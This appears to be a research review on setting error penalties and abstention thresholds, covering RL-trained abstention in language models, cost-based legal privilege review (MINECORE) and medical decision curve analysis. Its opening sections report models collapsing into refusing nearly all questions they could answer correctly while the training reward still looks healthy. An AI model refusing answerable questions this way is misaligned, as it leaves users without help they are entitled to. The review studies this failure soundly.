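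Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it on a mix of easier and harder factual questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 held-out questions from the easier group. When they forced the model to answer these, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the harder questions, and the model kept answering the easier ones.

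Training often includes a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior. Che and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this pull and the reward signal both fade as the probability of answering approaches zero. The average reward rises toward 0 because refusing everything scores higher than answering everything, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the run was going well. In a single run, a 7B model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 updates. The researchers designed the question mixture to make collapse possible and required the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so ordinary training may be less fragile.

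Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) predict in *Honesty Is a Race* that a model will keep answering if its starting accuracy is above the threshold. One of their small models was right on 70.1% of the grade-school math problems it answered, which puts the tipping point at a penalty of about 2.3. Slightly above that penalty, training can still raise the model's accuracy past the threshold before it stops answering, in which case it will continue to answer.

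*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining during training to prevent collapse. The reward starts from one minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, and the method subtracts from it to counter a collapse. This may well stabilize training, but it makes the reward depend on the model's ability and the state of the training run as well as on how bad an error is.

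### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model at each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, using penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. With no penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models' errors fell below 2%, and they abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

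At L = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around update 80, but on 10% by update 300. At L = 20, it ended up refusing every puzzle. When the researchers scored the L = 10 model at a penalty of 20, it earned 0.559 points per puzzle, while refusing everything earns 0. So training at L = 20 failed to find a good policy, even though the reward matched the utility.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of short medical multiple-choice questions. They also tested the medical models on MedQA, whose longer clinical cases were not in the training data. The rates below are shares of all questions.

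| Penalty L | MATH: abstained | MATH: wrong | MedMCQA: abstained | MedMCQA: wrong | MedQA: abstained | MedQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 46.2% | 21.9% | 24.4% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 6.1% | 78.9% | 5.2% | 74.0% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 5.2% | 92.8% | 0.9% | 94.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 2.8% | 99.6% | at most 0.4% | 99.5% | at most 0.5% |

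The same penalty has very different effects on different tasks. At L = 5, the math model abstains on 13% of problems and the medical model on 93%, because the medical model has much less knowledge of its subject. At L = 10, the medical model refuses nearly every question. A penalty of 10 requires 90.9% confidence, and none of the medical models in the table was right on more than 87.0% of the questions it answered, which makes this refusal different from the collapse on the puzzles. Even at L = 5, the medical model scores only about 1.6 points more per 100 MedMCQA questions than it would by refusing them all.

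The L = 1 model abstained mostly on questions that the L = 0 model tended to get wrong. On the 154 math problems where the L = 1 model abstained at least half the time, the L = 0 model got 33.6% right, compared with 88.5% on all problems.

### One model for each penalty, or one for all

Training five models to cover five penalties is expensive, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single math model with a penalty drawn at random from the five values and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It behaved much like a model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five.

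A model that ignores the stated number faces an average penalty of 3.6, so it can get a decent reward with a single compromise policy. To improve on that policy, training has to separate the effect of the number from the effects of the question and the sampled answer, which also change the reward. A model trained at a fixed penalty doesn't have this problem, because every wrong answer it samples receives the same penalty.

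Newer work suggests that a single model can do better than this. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace an earlier failure partly to a step in standard GRPO that divides each group's results by their standard deviation. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division makes the gap between them the same size whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 9. They removed this step and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that a few large penalties wouldn't dominate. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

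Mohamadi and colleagues' algorithm already left out the division, so the division can't explain their weak result. Large penalties or the shorter training may have caused it.

Separate models can also be combined in a cascade. Mohamadi and colleagues send each question to the L = 10 model first. If it abstains, the question goes to the L = 5 model, then to the L = 2, L = 1 and L = 0 models in turn, until one answers. On MATH, the cascade got 90.0% of problems right with 1.58 model calls per problem, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 answers by the L = 0 model.

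The cascade saves computation, but its last model answers nearly all the problems that the earlier models declined, so the cascade hardly ever abstains and gets 10.0% of problems wrong. At a penalty of 10, it scores about −10 points per 100 problems, while its first model alone scores 35. Someone who considers wrong answers that harmful should stop after the first model and send the remaining third of the problems to a person, if they can afford the reviews.

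### What an empirical choice of penalty leaves open

Mohamadi and colleagues describe the choice of penalty as empirical. They recommend looking at the error rate, the abstention rate, the accuracy of the answers given and the "deployment reward" on a development set. But computing a deployment reward requires an error penalty, which is what one is trying to choose. The other three measures show the effects of each penalty, but not which result is better.

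For every 100 MATH problems, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 prevents 2.5 errors but loses 19 correct answers, nearly eight for each error avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of an error and on who handles the problems the model doesn't answer. More validation data would make these estimates more precise, but wouldn't settle whether the higher penalty is worth using.

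The paper suggests, as illustrations, a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, but its own medical model refused almost every question at a penalty of 10. A developer who sees this will be tempted to lower the penalty until the model answers a useful share of questions. The penalty will then reflect what the model can do instead of the harm that an error causes. There may be a good reason to accept more errors, such as patients who would otherwise get no answer at all. In that case, abstaining also causes harm, and the utility function should include it.

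### TruthRL's fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fixed the penalty at 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and compared the three-way reward with a two-way reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. These are the results for Llama on CRAG when it could consult retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
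|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward halves the errors but lowers accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The two-way model is preferable only if the error penalty is below about 0.18. The lost correct answers can be a larger share of the questions the model can answer correctly. For Qwen without documents, training reduced the average error rate over four benchmarks from 61.4% to 12.9% and accuracy from 22.7% to 18.6%.

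Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, these are equivalent to penalties of 1/3 and 3. They kept the reward of 0 because it gave the highest "truthfulness", their term for the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. But that measure uses a penalty of 1, so it favors a model trained at 1. Rescored at a penalty of 3, the model trained with +0.5 earns 3.1 points per 100 questions, and the one trained with 0 earns −1.6. The experiment supports matching the training penalty to the scoring penalty, but it doesn't show that 1 is the right penalty.

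### Training the model or training a selector

One can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector that decides which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. The reward uses the scoring described earlier (1 − t, −t or 0), and the prompt states the threshold t. The researchers trained the answering model at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at two new ones, 0.65 and 0.85. They ran each version with three random seeds.

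Four versions of the reinforcement learning, labeled A to D, differed in the number of responses in a comparison group, the number of thresholds at which the model was trained on each question, and whether the reward depended on the threshold in the prompt.

To build the selector, the researchers had the original model produce four answers to each of 2,000 training questions from TriviaQA. They trained a second copy of the model to predict which answers were correct, calibrated its predictions on 500 other questions, and released an answer when the predicted probability exceeded t. A simpler filter used the original model's estimate of the probability that its answer was true, calibrated in the same way. The table shows averages over both test thresholds, except for selective risk, which is calculated from all the answers pooled together.

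| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told t | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| A: groups of four, one threshold per question | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 |
| B: groups of eight, one threshold per question | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 |
| C: groups of eight, all three thresholds | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
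| D: like C, but the reward always uses t = 0.75 | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| Filter on the model's own confidence | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

All four trained versions lost far fewer points than the untrained model, largely by abstaining more, but only C beat always abstaining on TriviaQA. The differences between the versions weren't consistent. C beat D by 0.051 and 0.075 points with two of the seeds and lost by 0.019 with the third. The 99% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to 0.084, so it is unclear whether tying the reward to the stated threshold helped.

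The reward may be part of the difficulty. When every response in a group is an answer, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels the change. The model can therefore learn about the penalty for errors only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

The selector did better than the simple filter at both thresholds. At 0.65, both released roughly 40% of answers, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At 0.85, the filter released two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9%, with an error rate of 11.3%.

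On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the selector still scored lower than always abstaining would. At a threshold of 0.85, it released 4.3% of the answers, and 33.8% of those were wrong. The researchers had calibrated it only on TriviaQA, and its probabilities were evidently too high for the new questions. Part of the shortfall arose because the grader accepted only listed answers. A partial human review raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero, and left its advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

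The comparison between the two approaches is uneven because the researchers, to save time, cut the reinforcement learning to 504 questions, while the selector learned from all 2,000. Even so, the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, and the three selector runs took 1.9. With limited computing time, the selector was clearly the better choice.

### Comparing the two at matched coverage

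Answering fewer questions usually lowers the error rate by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared methods at matched coverage in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They adjusted a selector's threshold until the selector released the same share of answers as a model trained to abstain. They used three open models and three sets of factual questions.

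First they applied selectors to the original, untrained models. TruthRL had a lower error rate because its training had also improved its answers. It was no better at choosing when to abstain. The original model would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a selector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

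Zhang and colleagues trained the models for accuracy alone and added a selector afterwards. Their best selector was a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. This combination had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Most of the advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average. The two approaches therefore perform similarly, and the stronger argument for the selector is that it gives more control over when the model answers.

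With a selector, changing the utility only requires changing one number, the threshold. A clinic whose reviewers are overloaded can lower it, and two customers with different error costs can share a model. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage, except for one abrupt drop when the reward rose from −1 to −0.9. A reward of −0.9 corresponds to a threshold of only 5%, so the model should still have answered nearly everything. The drop probably occurred because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes a gap of 0.1 between a wrong answer and an abstention count as much as a large one. Che and colleagues also recommend applying the threshold after training, to a confidence estimate that the model learns during training.

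The best evidence for training the utility into the model comes from Mohamadi and colleagues, who compared math models trained with a penalty for wrong answers to one trained to state its confidence. For a penalty of 10, they withheld the confidence model's answers when its stated confidence was below 91%. It got 42.7% of all problems right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained with that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. The two models didn't answer the same share of problems, and the cutoff was too strict for such imprecise confidences. With a cutoff of 83%, the confidence model would have scored 23 points per 100 problems instead of 17, still 12 points less than the model trained with the penalty. A model trained this way can also stop working on a problem when further effort no longer seems worthwhile, whereas a selector has to wait for a finished answer.

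A fixed training penalty therefore makes most sense when errors are very harmful, the amount of harm is unlikely to change, and someone checks that the model hasn't collapsed. If the harm is uncertain, a selector is safer because a mistake in its utility function is easy to correct. A mistake in a training penalty is harder to correct, because a selector added to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model declined to give.

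## Privilege review in lawsuits, with costs in dollars

In a lawsuit, some of the harm from a wrong decision is already a sum of money, which should make a utility function easier to write down. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, which must then search its files and hand them over. It may withhold documents protected by legal privilege, such as a client's exchanges with a lawyer about the case, but it lists these in a privilege log so that the other side knows they exist and can challenge the claim of privilege.

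Law firms often use classifiers to help find relevant documents, but they are more reluctant to use them to identify privileged ones, partly because the two mistakes have very different consequences. If a firm releases a privileged document, its opponent learns confidential legal advice and may be able to force a settlement. If the firm holds back a relevant document that isn't privileged, the opponent loses a piece of evidence and the court may impose a penalty. But the law requires only a reasonable review, and courts often forgive single mistakes.

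*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) proposes MINECORE, a method that compares the cost of a lawyer's review with the expected cost of the mistakes it would prevent.

### Three fates and six mistakes

The method starts with two classifiers. One estimates the probability v that a document is relevant, and the other estimates the probability q that it is privileged. If relevance and privilege are independent, the probability is v(1 − q) that the firm should release the document, vq that it should log it as privileged, and 1 − v that it should withhold it as irrelevant. Each of these three decisions can be wrong in two ways, so the utility function includes six error costs, plus the pay of the junior lawyers who check relevance and the senior lawyers who check privilege.

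*Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (Vinjumur, 2018) describes how Oard and colleagues got their figures from two lawyers and a technical expert in document review. Each lawyer thought of an actual case and explained the costs in a 60-minute call. The technical expert filled in a questionnaire about which of two mistakes was worse, and how many times worse.

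| Cost per document | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior review for relevance | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Senior review for privilege | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Releasing a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Releasing an irrelevant document | $5 | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| Logging a document the opponent should get | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Logging an irrelevant document | $3 | $2 | $1 |
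| Withholding a document the opponent should get | $15 | $8 | $1 |
| Withholding a privileged document without logging it | $15 | $8 | $1 |

The experts were free to imagine different cases, so the differences between the columns may not be disagreements. But the figures are very sensitive to each expert's answers, because the questionnaire multiplies the cost of a junior review by four ratios to get the cost of a wrongful release. If an expert doubles each ratio, the cost of a wrongful release rises sixteenfold.

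Reviewers' pay is also uncertain. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) reports rates from about $40 an hour for contract lawyers to $1,000 an hour for some lawyers at large firms. Five dollars buys seven and a half minutes of review at the lower rate and 18 seconds at the higher one. Yang and colleagues call MINECORE a rare exception in a field that mostly treats all review costs as equal.

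For a document that is certainly relevant, the choice between releasing and logging depends on a single threshold for q, the probability that the document is privileged. With the first expert's costs, releasing has an expected cost of $600q and logging $150(1 − q), so the system should release only if q is below 20%. In the terms used for question answering, the error penalty is 4 and the confidence threshold is 80%. The second expert's penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 91%, and the third's penalty of 1,000 gives 99.9%. The first expert's cost for a wrongful release is six times the second's, but the first requires less confidence because they also assign a high cost to logging a document that the opponent should get.

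Oard and colleagues give the example of a relevant document with a 30% chance of being privileged. Using the first expert's costs, the expected cost is $180 for releasing it and $105 for logging it, so the system should log it even though the claim of privilege is probably wrong.

### How the system picks documents for the lawyers

The system first chooses the action with the lowest expected cost for each document. It then calculates how much a junior lawyer's review would reduce the expected cost of mistakes.

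Suppose a document has a 50% chance of being relevant and a 1% chance of being privileged. With the first expert's costs, releasing it has an expected cost of 600 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.5 = $5.50. Withholding it would cost $7.50 and logging it about $76, so the system provisionally releases it. If the junior lawyer finds it irrelevant, the system withholds it and the expected cost falls to zero. If the lawyer finds it relevant, the system still releases it, at an expected cost of 600 × 0.01 = $6. The expected cost with the review is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = $3. The review saves $2.50 on average and costs $1, so it is worthwhile.

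The system ranks all documents by this saving. The junior lawyer reviews them from the top and stops at the first document whose saving doesn't exceed $1. If the money runs out early, the most valuable reviews are already done.

Next, the system updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation for the senior lawyer. If the junior lawyer found the document in the example relevant, releasing it has an expected cost of $6. A senior review would remove that cost for $5, so the system sends the document to the senior lawyer. By contrast, consider a document with a 95% chance of being relevant and a 0.5% chance of being privileged. A junior review would save only $0.25 and a senior review about $2.85, so the system releases the document without anyone reading it.

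A lawyer's review saves money only if the finding could change what happens to the document. If the system would release the document whatever the lawyer found, the review saves nothing, however uncertain the classifier is.

Because reviewers are paid, the absolute size of the error costs affects how many documents are worth reviewing. Doubling all six error costs doesn't change any of the thresholds between releasing, logging and withholding. But it doubles the expected savings from review while the lawyers' pay stays the same, so more documents go to a lawyer.

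### The eight cases as documents

Suppose the eight cases are relevant documents, and the probability of a correct answer is now the probability that a document isn't privileged. Releasing a privileged document costs $100, and at first the only options are to release a document or have a lawyer check it. The expected costs of releasing the documents are $2, $5, $8, $15, $20, $30, $40 and $60.

If a review costs $6, six documents go to a human and the expected total is 2 + 5 + 6 × 6 = $43. Releasing all eight would cost $180, and reviewing all eight would cost $48. If a review costs $25, only the three documents at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 go to a human, and the total is $125.

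Now suppose the system can log a document without review, and that logging one the opponent should get costs $25, which matches the first expert's ratio of 4 to 1. Logging the document at 0.40 costs 0.40 × 25 = $10 on average, compared with $60 for releasing it. If a review costs $6, the same six documents go to a human. At $25, none do, because the system can log the three doubtful documents at average costs of $17.50, $15 and $10. At $12, the human reviews the four documents from 0.85 to 0.60, and the system logs the one at 0.40 itself, even though that document is the most likely to be privileged.

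### Savings on a collection of news stories

No public collection of legal documents had labels for both relevance and privilege, so Oard and colleagues used Reuters news stories from 1996 and 1997. They trained the classifiers on 23,149 stories and tested the method on 199,328 others. One news topic, such as domestic politics, stood in for relevance, and another, such as commercial news, stood in for privilege. They tested 120 such pairs, choosing topics so that 3% to 7% of the stories were "relevant" and 1% to 20% of those were "privileged". The simulated lawyers always gave the correct label.

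They compared MINECORE with six other methods. Two were the extremes of using only classifiers and having lawyers check everything. The others gave lawyers the documents about which the classifiers were least certain, or those most likely to be relevant and free of privilege, with or without retraining the classifiers along the way. These are the median total costs, including both pay and mistakes:

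| Method | First expert's costs | Second expert's costs | Third expert's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINECORE | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Classifiers alone | $94,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Lawyers check everything | $248,000 | $248,000 | $248,000 |
| Least certain first | $106,000 | $26,000 | $10,000 |
| Least certain first, with retraining | $104,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Most likely to qualify for release first | $107,000 | $26,000 | $10,000 |
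| Most likely to qualify for release first, with retraining | $108,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |

With the first expert's costs, MINECORE was the cheapest method for all 120 pairs. Using the classifiers alone cost 29% more. The last four methods used about as many human reviews as MINECORE but still cost more than the classifiers alone, which used the table of costs to decide what to do with each document. Using the costs to make these decisions therefore saved more money than having lawyers review several thousand poorly chosen documents.

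Which documents went to humans depended greatly on the costs. For the pair of domestic politics and commercial news, lawyers did about 13,000 reviews with the first expert's costs, 2,100 with the second's and none with the third's.

These savings depend on accurate cost figures, because Oard and colleagues scored MINECORE with the same costs it had used to make its decisions. A firm that used the first expert's figures in a case that resembled the second expert's would pay for thousands of unnecessary reviews.

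### When handing over nothing is cheapest

The third expert's costs lead to no human review, which seems odd because that expert put the highest price on a wrongful release. *Improved risk minimization algorithms for technology-assisted review* (Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2023) describes this expert as the most extreme of the three, for whom keeping privileged documents from the opponent matters far more than anything else.

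Withholding is so cheap that the system would release a document certain to be relevant only if its chance of being privileged was below 0.1%. The system can withhold any document at an expected cost of at most $1, and even a junior review costs $1, so no review can save more than it costs. Raising the cost of a wrongful release to $1 million wouldn't change this.

The results suggest that it released almost nothing. The cost of checking everything implies that the median test had about 9,700 relevant documents. Withholding them all at $1 each would cost about $10,000, the median total in the table.

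No court would accept 9,700 missing documents, and the third expert probably meant only that a single missing document matters little. MINECORE adds up the cost of each mistake separately, so the 9,700th missing document costs as much as the first. Oard and colleagues acknowledge that courts may forgive a few errors but punish an excessive error rate, and they suggest nonlinear costs as future work. Molinari and colleagues still assumed linear costs five years later.

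The costs also include only those of the firm that holds the documents, so the opponent's loss counts only if it leads to a penalty for that firm. Oard and colleagues say that the two sides would have to agree on the costs, which might be difficult, since each would gain from different figures.

### Perfect reviewers and calibrated machines

Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, present a simpler version of the model for lawyers, with a review cost of $5 per document. In slides from 2017, they list its assumptions, including that people don't make mistakes, that machines accurately estimate how likely they are to be correct, and that machine time is free.

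The paper itself corrects the first assumption by adding the expected cost of the lawyers' mistakes to their pay. In the eight-case example, if the reviewer errs 5% of the time, a $6 review has an expected cost of $11. The document at 0.92 is then no longer worth reviewing, because releasing it costs only $8 on average.

MINECORE treats every reviewer's label as certain, but real reviewers may be much less reliable. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzes a review of 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. The junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that an independent expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior reviewers considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman stress that such disagreement is common and doesn't make either review unreasonable. If qualified people disagree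 this often about relevance, the cost of a "mistake" depends on whose judgment counts as correct.

The assumption about machines is harder to fix. Oard and colleagues suggest having lawyers check a sample of decisions at different levels of confidence and using the measured error rates. That works well enough when the threshold is 80%, but the third expert's threshold is 99.9%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 documents is privileged, lawyers would have to check about 3,000 and find none that are privileged. At $5 each, that costs $15,000, more than the median total for the whole case.

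Training can make the problem worse. Molinari and colleagues explain that legal teams usually train a classifier on documents it selects, often those most likely to be relevant. Relevant documents are then much more common in the training set than in the rest of the collection. Standard calibration assumes that the two sets are alike, so the probabilities for the remaining documents may still be wrong after calibration. Oard and colleagues largely avoided this in their experiment because they didn't select the training documents that way.

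### Putting a price on a lost case

Oard and colleagues suppose that wrongly releasing a privileged document has a 2% chance of leading to a $100,000 settlement, for an average cost of $2,000. They also suppose that the firm can withhold 4% more documents than are actually privileged before the court rejects all its privilege claims. With 500 privileged documents, that allows 20 mistakes. Dividing the same $100,000 by 20 gives a cost of $5,000 for each document wrongly withheld.

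In this example, wrongly withholding a document costs more than wrongly releasing one, the reverse of what all three experts said. Another illustration uses a 0.05% chance of a settlement instead of 2%, which cuts the price of a release from $2,000 to $50. Both figures are invented, but a lawyer would find little data for choosing between them.

The number of privileged documents matters just as much. In their opening example, Oard and colleagues assume that lawyers would find 99% of privileged documents and a classifier 80%, and that checking 50,000 relevant documents by hand would cost $250,000. They calculate that the classifier would release 9,500 more privileged documents than the lawyers would, but this is true only if all 50,000 are privileged. In that case, a full review pays for itself only if a wrongful release costs more than about $26. If 5,000 are privileged, the difference falls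 to 950 documents and the break-even cost rises to about $263.

A more basic objection is that some losses have no price. A client who loses a case because of a released email may also lose trust in the firm, and so may other clients who hear about it. Oard and colleagues concede that people struggle to express uncertain losses in the same units as certain expenses, and that asking a lawyer to fill in a table may not be enough. But they argue that estimating these costs only means putting numbers on factors that are easy to describe, and that people should use what they know even when it is incomplete.

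They recommend rerunning the model with different costs to see whether the decisions change. To allow for surprises that nobody can model, they suggest reviewing somewhat more documents than the model selects. They cite James Webb, the head of NASA, who told President Kennedy that Apollo would cost $20 billion when the engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. They also expect the model to help a lawyer explain to a client or an opponent why some documents were handed over unread.

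This is a good reply to the objection that the figures are uncertain. Even if nobody names a price for disclosing a privileged document, paying $5 to check a document with a one in 1,000 chance of being privileged implies a price of at least $5,000. The reply is weaker for losses that could ruin a client. The model minimizes the average total cost, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $100,000. A small company that couldn't survive losing $10 million would reasonably pay for more review than the average justifies.

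### Language models in privilege review

Recent work with language models has mostly been about improving or testing the classifiers, and less about the costs. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, studied a different privilege, which lets US government agencies keep their internal deliberations private. They gave models 4,502 sentences, 1,291 of them deliberative, from Clinton White House documents. They wanted a model that could run on an agency's own computers, because agencies often can't send unreviewed documents to an outside company.

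Larooij and Graus got their best results from the small open model Qwen3.5 9B when they asked it to reason in steps and showed it examples that it had previously got wrong. It found 80% of the deliberative sentences, and 54% of the sentences it flagged were deliberative. BERT, an older language model that other researchers had trained for this task, found 71%, and 73% of its flags were correct. Larooij and Graus prefer Qwen's result because they consider a missed sensitive passage worse than an unnecessary redaction.

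Qwen missed about 258 deliberative sentences and wrongly flagged 873, while BERT missed about 374 and wrongly flagged 339. Qwen made 116 fewer misses but 534 more false alarms, so it is preferable only if a miss is at least 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For the three legal experts, a wrongful release was 4, 10 and 1,000 times as bad as unnecessary logging. If those ratios applied here, the first expert should choose BERT and the other two Qwen. The comparison may overstate BERT's accuracy, since its training and test sentences could come from the same official's files.

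Neither model is accurate enough to work alone on files where a single release could be costly. Larooij and Graus also prompted for only a yes or no, and without a probability, MINECORE can't calculate which sentences are worth a lawyer's time.

Commercial tools can have the same limitation. The opioid study that Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed tested a generative AI tool from the legal software company Relativity, for relevance only. The tool sorts documents into a few categories, which leaves two usable cutoffs, one strict and one liberal. Cormack and Grossman see no principled way to choose between them. Relativity declined to tell them what heavy use would cost, so they couldn't include its price in the comparison. An older method, trained on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions, performed about as well. It also estimates how many relevant documents each cutoff would find, so a lawyer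 who knows the costs can use them to choose a cutoff.

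## Medical questions, with an exchange rate set by clinicians

Many doctors can say how many unnecessary biopsies they would carry out to find one cancer, though few would put a dollar figure on a missed cancer the way the lawyers did for a released document. The number of biopsies is an exchange rate between the two harms, and it can replace a price because the decision depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

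*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer among similar patients. Nine of the ten would be unnecessary, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This doctor should order a biopsy when the risk of cancer is above 10%. In general, someone who accepts k unnecessary actions for each harm prevented should act when the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + k).

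### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned this idea into a way of comparing medical prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They score a model by its net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt).

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number the model flags who have the disease, and FP (false positives) is the number it flags who don't. The threshold probability, pt, is the lowest risk at which the doctor or patient would choose to act.

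At that risk, acting and waiting are equally good, so pt times the benefit of treating a sick patient equals (1 − pt) times the harm of treating a healthy one. The harm is therefore pt/(1 − pt) times the benefit. At a threshold of 10%, this fraction is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary biopsies equals the benefit of finding one cancer. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies.

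*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* (2019) traces the formula to Peirce, who gave each true positive a profit and each false positive a loss. In medicine, usually nobody can measure either one, but dividing the formula by the profit leaves only the ratio of loss to profit to specify.

The exchange rate can determine whether a test is worth using. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, and a test flags 40% of the men who have it and 10% of those who don't. Per 100 men, using the test finds four cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, the test has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, compared with 0 for a biopsy for everyone. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefits are 0.035 for the test and 0.053 for a biopsy for everyone, so a doctor who would accept nineteen unnecessary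 biopsies per cancer found should biopsy everyone instead of using the test.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. If one model is best at every reasonable threshold, doctors can adopt it without agreeing on an exchange rate. But the doctor has to choose the threshold itself by weighing the two harms. Vickers and colleagues call the belief that the curve can show which threshold to use "a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding".

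A few percentage points' difference in the threshold can matter. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* (2026) compares a prostate cancer model with an existing rule for ordering biopsies. At a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more significant cancers. Raising the threshold therefore avoids 15 more unnecessary biopsies but misses six more cancers, a ratio of 2.5 biopsies per missed cancer. A doctor who would do three unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer should stay at 25%.

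### From biopsies to deferrals

The same calculation works for a system that can defer, with a wrong answer in place of the disease and a human check in place of the biopsy. A clinician willing to check nine sound answers to catch one harmful one wants the system to defer when its chance of error is above 10%. This sets the confidence threshold at 90%, so the exchange rate is another way to state the error penalty L.

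This clinician defers five of the eight cases in the example. The table also shows the policies of a clinician who says four and one who says nineteen. The last two columns give net benefit multiplied by eight, so one unit is one caught error.

| Sound answers worth checking per error | Deferral threshold | Cases deferred | Errors caught | Errors left | Sound answers checked | Net benefit | Net benefit of deferring all eight |
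|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 3 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | 5 | 1.65 | 0.15 | 3.35 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| 19 | 5% | 6 | 1.73 | 0.07 | 4.27 | 1.51 | 1.47 |

The case at 0.80 falls exactly on the first clinician's threshold and the case at 0.95 on the last clinician's, so each is indifferent between answering and deferring on that case. For the clinician who says nineteen, choosing cases by confidence is hardly better than checking every case.

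The exchange rate describes the last case worth checking, not the average one. The clinician who says nine checks only about two sound answers for each error caught. Even checking all eight cases would mean only 3.4 sound answers per error. If a clinic asked its doctors what average ratio they would tolerate and they said nine, the clinic might wrongly conclude that they wanted to check every case.

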